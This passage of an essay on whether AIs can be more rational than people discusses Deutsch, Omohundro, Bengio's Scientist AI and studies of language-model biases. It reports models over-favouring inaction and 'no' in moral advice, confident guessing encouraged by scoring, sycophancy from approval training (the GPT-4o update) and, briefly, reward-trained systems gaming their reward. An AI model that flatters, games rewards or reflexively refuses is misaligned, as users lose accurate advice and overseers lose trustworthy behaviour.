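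Slow can make up for this by doing every step three times and taking the majority answer. It then completes the calculation without a mistake about 99.997% of the time, provided its errors are independent and it counts the votes correctly. This supports Temple's view that thinking can tolerate mistakes. But the correction makes Slow take three times as long, and it only works on random errors. If Slow always gets a certain step wrong in the same way, all three attempts will give the same wrong answer.

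Deutsch knows that two machines able to compute the same things may not compute them equally fast. He told Patel that it is important to separate limits of time and memory from limits on what a machine could compute at all. These are separate, but any comparison of the rationality of people and AIs has to include both, because nobody has unlimited time to form a belief.

### Adding speed and memory to people

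Deutsch's main reply is that people can have whatever hardware an AGI has. In *David Deutsch*, an episode of the company Sana's podcast, he says that a very fast AGI is just an AGI with a fast computer, and "a human can have a fast computer". He already works faster than he used to because his computer and software have improved. He accepts that a pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will do ten times as much thinking, but says that existing people can gain this advantage too.

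He also points out that fast thinking doesn't speed up everything. An astronomer who has to wait three years for data from a satellite will wait three years however fast her computer is. Pinker agrees, and thinks the pace of experiments will limit knowledge, as the pace of trials does in medicine. This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI could know everything within days, but a weaker one to the idea that an AI could be more rational, because rationality is about how well someone uses the data they have.

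A fast computer also speeds up a scientist's calculations but not her thinking. Suppose a project takes her 100 days, 90 on calculations and 10 on thinking about what the results mean. A computer that is a million times faster reduces the 90 days to about 8 seconds, but the project still takes 10 days. An AGI that did all its thinking on the faster computer would finish in about 9 seconds. To keep up, the scientist would have to speed up her own thinking.

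Deutsch could answer that people will eventually speed up brains as well. Patel doubted this would be easy, and nobody knows how to do it. Even if it is possible, claim (5) would be true only of people who have had the upgrade. Deutsch's reply to Rees has the same problem. If people count as capable of anything a device attached to their brains could do, then no machine can ever surpass them, because any machine could be the device. That would protect claim (5) by making it nearly empty. Someone who wants to know whether to trust an AI's judgement over their own is asking about the brain they have now.

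### Biases that protect themselves

Temple might accept all this and say that a universal mind will still correct its errors in the end. But a mind has to notice a bias before it can correct it, and some biases prevent it from seeing the evidence against them. For example, a manager who believes that people without degrees make poor engineers won't hire any, so she never sees one do well. If she instead believed they were all excellent, she would hire some and soon find out she was wrong.

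In his Nautilus essay, Deutsch describes patterns of thought that protect misconceptions, such as those of a man who can't see the evidence that he isn't Napoleon, or a crank who thinks peer reviewers are conspiring to suppress the truth. The Spectator's *David Deutsch* (2025) reports his theory of "irrational memes", ideas that spread by disabling people's ability to evaluate ideas or invent new ones. One example he gives is antisemitism, which he thinks is at least 2,500 years old.

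Deutsch also told Sana that there is no limit to how large people's errors can be, because people are general-purpose explainers. He thinks every creative society before the Enlightenment destroyed itself by impeding its own ability to solve problems. So on his account, universal minds have stayed trapped in serious errors for centuries, and those errors have destroyed whole societies. They may have been able to escape, but knowing that does little to establish how rational they were.

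The agent AIXI can follow a bad routine forever, but people usually escape such traps because somebody else criticises them. The manager may hear about a rival firm whose best engineer never went to university. This is why Deutsch, following Popper, considers traditions of criticism so important.

Self-protecting biases are a danger for AIs too. Deutsch argues that a billion exact copies of one AGI would be worth little more than one, because people are valuable for their differences. This seems too strong as an economic prediction, since copies can divide up the work, but it is a good point about criticism. A billion copies with the same blind spot could all check an argument and miss the same mistake, just as Slow's three votes can all be wrong. This shows only that universality doesn't guarantee that biases will be temporary, so the design of a mind can make a lasting difference. It doesn't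 favour people over AIs, or the reverse.

### What Deutsch says about language models

Deutsch doesn't think today's AI systems are universal explainers. In the recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he and Siskin describe AI as the opposite of AGI, so progress in one is not progress in the other. Deutsch does find language models useful, and told Sana that he writes perhaps twice as fast with them. But he has called them "nothing like" an AGI, and in December 2025 he told The Spectator that they are not the way to achieve one.

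Deutsch thinks current AI doesn't choose what to think about. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, which is different from turning prompts into output. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him to imagine that a future model solved quantum gravity (combining quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity) and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates the conversation to 24 September 2025.

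This test is more generous than the one he gave Sana, where he said that the sign of an AGI would be a published theory, not anything in the machine. The theory would explain what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property must have it. Someone who accepts only such a theory could not count the solution to quantum gravity as evidence of AGI.

Since then, language models have contributed new mathematics. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that an amateur, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem. The model supplied the main logical idea, and leading mathematicians verified it. These results don't pass Altman's test, because people chose the problems. Deutsch might also class them with mental arithmetic, which he calls a mindless game with a well-defined objective. When Pinker praised a ChatGPT poem as creative, Deutsch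 said that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before.

But a calculator uses a known method to do sums that anyone could do, and nobody had a method for Price's problem. A system that can find the key idea in an old problem but doesn't choose its own problems looks a lot like the half-mind that Temple thought impossible.

Some AI researchers share part of Deutsch's view. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports an argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Zahavy accepts that language models can find patterns, make deductions and choose the best explanation from a list, but he thinks they can't invent a kind of cause that nobody has described. They learn by reducing errors, he argues, and before a scientific revolution there may be hardly any errors to reduce. When Einstein began work on gravity, the only known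 failure of Newton's theory was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a machine would have given the same explanation.

This is a reasonable conjecture about how language models learn, but it gives little reason to think they are less rational than people, who fail in similar ways. Astronomers believed in Vulcan, and they and nearly everyone else failed to think of Einstein's theory.

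Deutsch's low opinion of language models also undermines the argument from universality for claim (5). That argument was that two universal minds must be equals in the end, so it doesn't apply to language models if they aren't universal minds. They might be less rational than people, or more rational about everything except which problems to work on.

### Machines that repair themselves

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Temple in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that an AI able to change its own design would tend to become more rational, whatever its goals were, because being irrational would leave it with less of what it wanted.

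Suppose a purchasing program prefers supplier A to supplier B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a $1 fee to switch to one it prefers. It switches from C to B, from B to A, and from A back to C, spending $3 to end up where it started. If it continues, it will run out of money. A program that can examine its own preferences can predict this and remove the cycle before it loses anything. Evolution can't predict faults, so it removes only those that have harmed creatures often enough. People can sometimes predict their own faults, but they can't rewrite their brains.

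Omohundro recognised that perfect rationality would take too much computation, and expected real systems to concentrate on the decisions that matter most to them. He therefore predicted that they would become more rational but not perfectly rational, which is enough for a critic of claim (5).

A system has to recognise an error before it can remove it, and it has to use its present beliefs to do so. Suppose an AI manages a warehouse worth $1 million. It thinks the chance of a fire destroying the warehouse this year is one in a billion, when it is really one in a hundred. Someone offers it a better way of predicting fires for $10. The AI expects fires to cost it a tenth of a cent a year on average, so it declines. The true average is $10,000. The AI's arithmetic is correct, but its wrong estimate of the risk leads it to reject a method that could correct that estimate.

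If the AI had thought there was even a 1% chance that one warehouse in a hundred burns down each year, it would have expected to lose about $100, enough to make the upgrade worth considering. But nothing in Omohundro's argument ensures that a system starts with this doubt. Circular preferences are easy to find because they conflict with each other, but a false belief that fits all the system's other beliefs is much harder to find. The believer in faked moon landings, for example, could remove every inconsistency and still be wrong.

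Other errors may survive because they do the system little harm. A program that trades shares loses nothing by being wrong about the age of the universe. If an error costs a system one cent a year, and finding and fixing it takes a dollar of computing time, the fix would take a century to pay for itself. So the argument gives a reason to expect accurate beliefs where they help a system achieve its goals, and much less reason to expect them elsewhere. An error that barely affects the system could still harm the people who rely on its answers.

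Another problem, raised in Deutsch's dialogue with Pinker, is whether a creative mind can have fixed goals. Deutsch imagines people in 1900 building a machine to find ways of generating electricity. If they had designed it so that it couldn't think about uranium, it would never have invented nuclear power. He argues that a creative machine also has to be able to change its values, or it will eventually run out of ideas. If so, what counts as a serious error may change as the machine develops. Pinker replied that a machine's goals could be limited even if its knowledge wasn't. He seems right about this example, since the machine could revise its ideas about steam, sunlight and uranium while keeping the goal of generating electricity.

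The strongest part of Omohundro's case may be that an AI can experiment on itself. It could make a copy, change one feature of the copy and give both versions 10,000 questions with known answers. If the original gets 20% wrong and the copy gets 18% wrong, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand trials. The AI could then keep the change and test another. People can compare methods of teaching or forecasting, but nobody can run two versions of the same brain side by side. This advantage is greatest where someone already knows the answers, and smallest for questions such as whether a new theory in physics is true.

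### Scientist AI

Another approach is to build rationality in from the start. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025). Their main concern was that powerful systems with goals of their own are dangerous, so Scientist AI has no goals and is meant only to explain and predict. Because it has nothing to lose by being wrong, its training has to make it rational, rather than Omohundro's incentive.

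The design has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the data and gives each a probability by Bayes' rule. The other combines the theories' predictions to answer questions with probabilities.

Suppose that some customers of a bakery fall ill, and that most of them had eaten cream cakes. The theory generator might produce these theories:

| Theory | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Product | New probability |
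|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cream | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 93% |
| A virus | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 5% |
| Bad tap water | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 2% |

Someone then asks whether a customer who has only tap water tomorrow will fall ill. Suppose the chance is 1% if the cream is bad, 10% if there is a virus and 40% if the water is bad. Weighting these chances by the new probabilities of the three theories gives 2.2%. A system that believed only the best theory would have estimated 1%. Keeping the unlikely theories more than doubles the estimated risk, which is the kind of caution Bengio and his colleagues want.

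If thousands of web pages repeat a rumour about the bakery, a language model in its basic training learns to predict that people will write such things. Scientist AI would take it as a fact only that people wrote them, and would look for theories that explain why, such as that the rumour is true or that people are copying one another. In principle, this approach could help it avoid learning human errors from human text.

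No computer could go through every possible theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the exact Bayesian answers. Bengio and his colleagues expect the approximation to improve as the network gets larger and has more computing time. They see this as an advantage over systems trained with rewards, which may use extra computing power to find ways to get the reward without doing what people wanted.

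But more computation only brings the system closer to the answer its prior and data support, so if the prior is bad, the system gets closer to a bad answer. Bengio and his colleagues favour priors that give more weight to simple theories, which raises the old question of what language to use when measuring simplicity. The guarantees in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a related paper by Bengio and others, depend on the true theory having a prior above zero. Because even approximate Bayesian inference is intractable in the worst case, nobody can guarantee that a practical amount of computation will produce a close approximation.

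The theory generator may matter even more. Suppose the nuts on top of the cream cakes caused the illness, and that this theory started out as likely as bad cream and fits the evidence equally well. If the generator had produced this theory, the system would have assigned bad cream a probability of 48%. Because it didn't, the system assigns 93%. The calculation is correct, and nothing in it shows that a theory is missing. A larger system would probably include the nut theory but could still miss another, and any learner's results are limited by its hypothesis class.

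Scientist AI is closer to Temple's own sketch than the dispute between Bayesians and Popperians suggests. It has one part that makes conjectures and another that evaluates them using Bayes' rule, whereas Temple left the evaluation unexplained. A Popperian could still object that Scientist AI has no problem of its own to solve, and that a theory's probability is a poor measure of how much it explains. Zahavy's example is perhaps more worrying. As searches for the planet Vulcan failed, the system could have moved its confidence to Einstein's theory, but only if it had already come up with that theory.

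The 2025 paper presents a research plan and doesn't test a complete system, but parts of the method had already worked on a small scale. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and colleagues, including Bengio, trained a language model to produce different lines of reasoning in proportion to their probability under Bayes' rule. Ordinary training for rewards tends to make a model produce only a few of them. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit with about $30 million from donors, to develop Scientist AI.

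## The errors language models make, and what training does to them

Nobody has built a complete Scientist AI, but language models are widely used. Researchers have given them many of the tests that psychologists use on people. Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, to make it behave like a helpful assistant. Both stages are a kind of education, so the test results are relevant to claim (3), that AIs will make new mistakes of their own, and claim (4), that their rationality depends mainly on how rational their education is.

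Language models make some mistakes about as often as people do. They make other human mistakes more often, and a few of their mistakes seem to be new. To tell these apart, a study has to give people the same test, and many studies don't.

### Advice that changes with the question

Suppose a nurse finds out a colleague has been falsifying records. She asks a chatbot whether she should report him, and it answers no. In a new conversation she asks whether she should keep quiet, and it answers no again. The chatbot's answers lean towards the word "no" itself, since a simple preference for doing nothing would have produced a yes to the second question.

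Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that language models tend to prefer inaction and to answer "no". In their first experiment, 285 people from a representative American sample and four language models considered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

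The language models also seemed more altruistic than people, but part of this was the same preference for inaction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the unselfish option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none.

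Psychologists have known for decades that people prefer inaction, a tendency they call omission bias, so the models' preference for it is an amplified human error. The preference for "no" is closer to a new error. It appeared in a second experiment with 474 people, and again in a third with 491 people, which used everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum. In the Reddit problems, the gap between "yes" and "no" wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

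People show a gap too, and the least biased model's was only about twice as large. The direction of the models' bias is also unusual. People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever they are asked. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for this tendency in models and instead found a bias towards "no", even where "no" meant agreement. Replacing the neutral labels A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of English answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model.

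A bias is not always a mistake. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental shortcuts often work well, and suggests judging a bias by how well it works in practice. An adviser who knows little about the nurse's hospital might have good reason to favour doing nothing. Advice that reverses when she rewords the question is much harder to defend, because at least one of the two answers must be bad.

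### Older models and famous puzzles

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, found errors that look even less human. They gave twelve reasoning puzzles to seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2, and repeated each puzzle ten times. Psychologists had already used the puzzles to study human errors, so the researchers compared the models with those known errors instead of testing a new group of people.

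One puzzle is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The quizmaster, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three, but most people think it makes no difference. The smallest Llama 2 model also concluded that it makes no difference, but only after stating that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching. Hardly anyone would reach the usual wrong answer that way.

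GPT-4 did best, giving a correct answer with correct reasoning 69% of the time. It made the typical human error in 4% of its answers and some other error in 15%. GPT-3.5 made the human error in 22% and some other error in 44%. Typical human errors accounted for no more than about 37% of the wrong answers in any of the seven models. The same model would also solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail it on the next.

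These models are now obsolete, and their strange errors may have been a stage in the development of language models. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite work by Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that as OpenAI's models grew, most of their answers changed from strange errors to typically human errors, and then to correct answers. But the puzzles are famous, and their solutions may have been in a model's training data. Earlier researchers found that small changes in wording could make GPT-3 do much worse on such tasks. A correct answer to the Monty Hall problem is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason about probability.

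### Newer models and the word "no"

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for omission bias with pairs of questions that swap what happens by default. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver tells him to, and the question is whether to tell him. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver stops him, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will say yes, then no. Someone who says no to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so the two answers have in common only that the driver does nothing.

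The table shows how often nine of the models gave each kind of answer on 218 such pairs.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
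| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. GPT-4o is one of the models in which Cheung and colleagues found the bias, but it hardly has it here. When it contradicts itself, it favours action slightly more often than inaction.

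These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when told to reason like five different kinds of moral philosopher. On random samples from the wider pool, the rates were roughly half as high. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether the newer models are still worse than people.

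Another problem is that doing nothing always meant saying "no". A model with no bias towards inaction but a strong bias towards saying "no" would get the same score as a model biased towards inaction. The test therefore cannot separate the amplified error from the new one.

Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of reducing the bias. In one, which is close to Popper's advice, the model gives a tentative answer, states the best case against it in one sentence, and then answers again. On average this made the bias worse. Gemma 3 12B chose inaction both times in 81% of the pairs, up from 55%. Reasoning step by step before answering worked better. It reduced Gemma's rate of choosing inaction both times to about 10%, although its rate of choosing action both times rose from 1% to 23%. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model which answers first then rationalises its answer. A test of one short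 prompt can't refute Popper's philosophy of science, but the result fits Yvain's complaint about the five-step method, that criticism helps only critics who can already tell a good objection from a bad one.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) investigates what biases a model towards "no". Huang gave twenty moral dilemmas to ten recent models, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. A model that answers "no" might be rejecting the proposal, favouring the word "no", or choosing whichever option comes last. To separate these explanations, Huang changed one thing at a time. He varied whether the question asked if the model approved of an action or opposed it, and whether "yes" or "no" came first.

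Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had the largest apparent bias. When "yes" came first, it was 91 percentage points less likely to support the same course of action if that meant saying "yes" than if it meant saying "no". When "no" came first, the difference was 49 points. The average of the two, 70 points, is the bias against the word "yes", and half the difference between them, 21 points, is the bias against whichever answer came first. A model this biased is grossly incoherent. If it nearly always answers "no", both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes it, the two probabilities add up to almost zero instead of 1.

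Other recent models have a different bias. The ordinary comparison found almost no bias in Luna, a version of GPT-5.6. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna showed a 42-point bias towards affirming whatever the question asked. In ordinary questions, a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled this out. A test that only reverses the question would have rated Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst.

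Every configuration had at least one bias that Huang considered statistically distinguishable from zero. He made about a dozen comparisons for each configuration without adjusting for the number, so one false positive in each would not be surprising. But effects of 42 or 70 points are too large to explain this way. More reasoning reduced some of the biases. Sonnet 4.5's gap fell from 91 points to 21, and Luna's bias towards affirming fell from 42 to 22. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting. Neither newer nor larger models were consistently better.

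Huang also let the models say in their own words what they would do, and had other models classify their decisions. The classifiers agreed that the answer took a side in 97.5% of about 23,000 cases, and they never assigned the same answer to opposite sides. The decisions also agreed fairly well with separate ratings of how acceptable each action was. Much of the new error is in how models turn a judgement into a one-word answer, so the nurse would probably get steadier advice if she asked an open question.

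This also weakens some earlier comparisons with people. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral choices, and concluded that previous claims about those choices "cannot be upheld". Claim (3) still holds, since people rarely reverse a moral judgement because of a label. But the newest models don't all lean towards "no", so a list of typical AI errors from 2024 would already need revising.

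### A group without a teacher

Temple compared AIs to children on a deserted island who form their own culture. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran an experiment resembling this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They put copies of a language model in groups of 24 to 200, paired them at random, and asked both members of each pair to choose a name from a list. The two earned points if they chose the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its own recent rounds but no information about the rest of the group. After enough rounds, nearly all the copies chose the same name without being told which one to choose. Groups of people do the same in similar games.

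The group also tended to settle on certain names more often than others, even when single copies had no preference for them on their first choice. Suppose there are only two names, and a copy is equally likely to start with either. After a failed round, copies that chose the first name switch 50% of the time, while copies that chose the second switch 55% of the time. Each failed round then moves the group slightly towards the first name on average. Testing a single copy on its first choice would show no bias, but the group would usually end up with the first name.

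This is an example of a bias that comes from interaction, and a reason to test AI systems in groups as well as alone. But no name in the game is more correct than any other, so the experiment shows that models can form a shared habit, not that they can form a shared false belief. The same process could spread a correction, or it could spread a false belief if copies adopted a popular error more readily than they gave it up.

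Language models also differ from the children on the island because they are trained on the products of our culture, including published research on how groups form conventions. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025 that the models may have identified the game and reproduced the outcome described in their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues maintain that groups of models can have dynamics of their own, though they accept that more work is needed.

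### Which part of the education is to blame?

In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only been pretrained, one had been fine-tuned as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no". All three began with the same pretraining, so this is good evidence that fine-tuning can create a new error, or at least bring one out. Maier told Dolan that the attempt to make the model behave well had caused the biases. People rate one answer at a time, so they would not notice that the model gives opposite advice when someone rewords the question.

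Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a different conclusion by swapping the fine-tuning examples of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published their training data. They fine-tuned each model three times on its own examples and three times on the other's, then tested the resulting models for 32 biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate.

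Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same examples. On a common measure of how well a grouping fits, which has a maximum of 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning scored 0.03. Neither grouping is very tight, but pretraining clearly matters more to the biases than fine-tuning does. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

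Fine-tuning may turn a weak tendency into a visible bias, while pretraining affects the direction of that bias, which would reconcile the two studies. Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 had little tendency to prefer valid arguments with believable conclusions (0.04 and −0.03). Afterwards, T5 had a strong tendency to prefer them (0.50) and OLMo had a bias in the opposite direction (−0.32). Neither study shows that fine-tuning and pretraining affect the preference for "no" in the same way, since it was not among the 32 biases.

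It is harder to separate the effects of training from those of design. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining, so the results could partly reflect how they were built. This is less of a problem for Llama 2 and Mistral, which are the same size and similar in design. Size also seems to matter, because the larger models consistently did better in the deer test, but Lee and colleagues warn that those models may have been trained differently.

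Claim (4) also means something different for a language model than for a child. A child is born with a brain that millions of years of evolution have shaped, and school adds to that. A language model starts as a network of random numbers that produces gibberish, so training has to supply what both evolution and school give a child. Its rationality therefore trivially depends on training, in the broad sense that it would have none otherwise. The interesting question is whether better training makes a model more rational when its design and size stay the same.

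### Exams that reward guessing

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation. All three gave a wrong title. A person who had never seen the dissertation would probably say they didn't know.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model can learn the patterns in how common words are spelled, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. If the text never mentions the birthday, one date looks as plausible as another. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the facts that appear exactly once in the text to estimate the share of facts that are missing. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has only been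 through pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The model could still answer "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues think it rarely does because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first guesses on the other 40 and gets 4 right and 36 wrong, so it scores 64. The second answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. Developers who choose the model with the higher score will choose the one that guesses.

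They propose telling the model how confident it must be before answering, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, which is 3 points for t = 75%. An answer with a 75% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as saying "I don't know", and a less certain answer has a negative expected score. The guessing model would now score 64 − 108 = −44, and the other would still score 60.

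This explains why a model would learn to guess, but the explanation depends on what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents contains it. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain. By this definition, a popular myth copied from Wikipedia is a fact and a new scientific discovery is a hallucination. The theory can describe the errors a model adds to its sources, but not those already in them. A Popperian would find this a strange standard for knowledge, since every good new theory would fail it.

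Language models still make confident errors. The proofs that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026 came from one of the strongest mathematical models at the time. But the grading argument suggests that many such errors result from bad training, which is roughly what we would expect from claim (4).

Fine-tuning can also make a model's confidence less accurate. Pretraining tends to produce good calibration, because a model that gives a word an 80% chance when the word comes next only 60% of the time can improve its predictions by lowering the figure. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) measured the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The gap was 0.7 percentage points after pretraining, and it grew to 7.4 points after the further training that made the model more useful as an assistant.

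Training can avoid this damage. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained models to give an answer and a confidence level. Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse. When they also subtracted from the reward the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), calibration improved and the answers were no less accurate. De Finetti used the same squared error to penalise incoherent probabilities. Under this rule, a model with a 70% chance of being right does best by stating 70%, so it gains nothing by claiming certainty.

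### Rewarding agreement

Developers often can't tell whether an answer is right, so they ask people whether they like it, and people like answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, and that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear.

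A small difference in ratings can be enough to teach a model to agree with users when they are wrong. Suppose that users approve of 80% of answers that agree with them and 60% of answers that don't, and that they are wrong 30% of the time. A model that always tells the truth agrees with them 70% of the time, so its approval rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%. A model that always agrees gets 80%, so training for approval would favour it even though 30% of its answers are false.

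On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' ideas, however bad, and reinforced their doubts and anger. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Small trials had suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

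Models can pick up flattery from human text, and training on approval amplifies it because the people who grade the model are susceptible to flattery. This supports claim (4) in an uncomfortable way, since the graders' own irrationality shaped what the model learned. It also shows that this kind of fault can be easier to remove from an AI than from a person, who can't be restored to an earlier version. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of its model with an earlier one within days.

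It is less clear whether newer models still flatter people. Huang cites Parikh's 2026 study of 45 language models, whose title refers to a "generational reversal" of the tendency. If that is right, developers have largely corrected the fault, or even overcorrected it. A model that disagrees with users to avoid flattering them would be no more accurate than one that agrees to please them.

### Teaching a model to change its mind

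If bad grading can make a model less rational, better training might improve its reasoning. Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026). A model had to recommend one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds, and learned after each round which flight the user preferred. Someone who picks an expensive direct flight over a cheap one with two stops probably cares more about time than money. A good adviser should learn from these choices and make better recommendations as the rounds go on.

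The models Qiu and colleagues tested improved less than Bayes' rule would allow, and seeing more of the users' choices after the first round helped them little. Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned small versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen on the recommendations of a program that applied the rule exactly. The program could do this because the researchers had limited the users' preferences to a set that a computer could go through one by one.

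The program's early recommendations were often wrong, because it had seen hardly any of the user's choices. Qiu and colleagues also tried a teacher that already knew each user's preferences and never made a mistake, but models learned more from the program. Its recommendations showed how much to conclude from the evidence so far, while the perfect teacher's showed only the answer. The models also got better at recommending hotels and products from a shopping site, which the training hadn't covered.

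This is probably the best evidence for claim (4), since the lessons improved the models without changing their design or size. It also counts against the view that rational habits have to be built in from the start. But it gives no reason to think AIs can't become more rational than people, since the program that taught these models followed Bayes' rule more exactly than any person could.

This training improves only how a model updates its beliefs and, as with Scientist AI, correct updating can't make up for a bad prior or a missing theory. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) refers to this limit in its title. Developers also need a teacher program that already weighs each piece of evidence correctly. They could write one quickly for the flight task, but nobody knows how to write one for a new theory in physics.

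## AI systems and people compared on measured tasks

Puzzles and moral dilemmas reveal particular errors, but testing claim (5), that AIs will not be more rational than people, requires comparing the two over a wide range of questions. Forecasting is probably the best comparison available. The questions can be about elections, epidemics, wars or prices, and a model can't have memorised the answers because nobody knows them yet. Later events show whose forecasts were more accurate.

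### Which people, and with how much time?

Temple didn't say which people he meant, which matters because an AI could forecast better than most people but worse than the best. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. If rationality depends on education, as claim (4) says, superforecasters are the fairest comparison for a trained AI, because they too have been trained through practice and feedback.

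The result of a comparison also depends on how much time people get. A forecast from a group of superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. The AI would presumably win easily if people also had only ten minutes, so a test of what people can do has to give them longer.

Many human forecasters already use AI for research. If people who simply copy an AI's forecasts also counted as human forecasters, no AI could ever beat people, and claim (5) would be as empty as it was when any machine could count as an attachment to a brain.

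### Scoring a forecast

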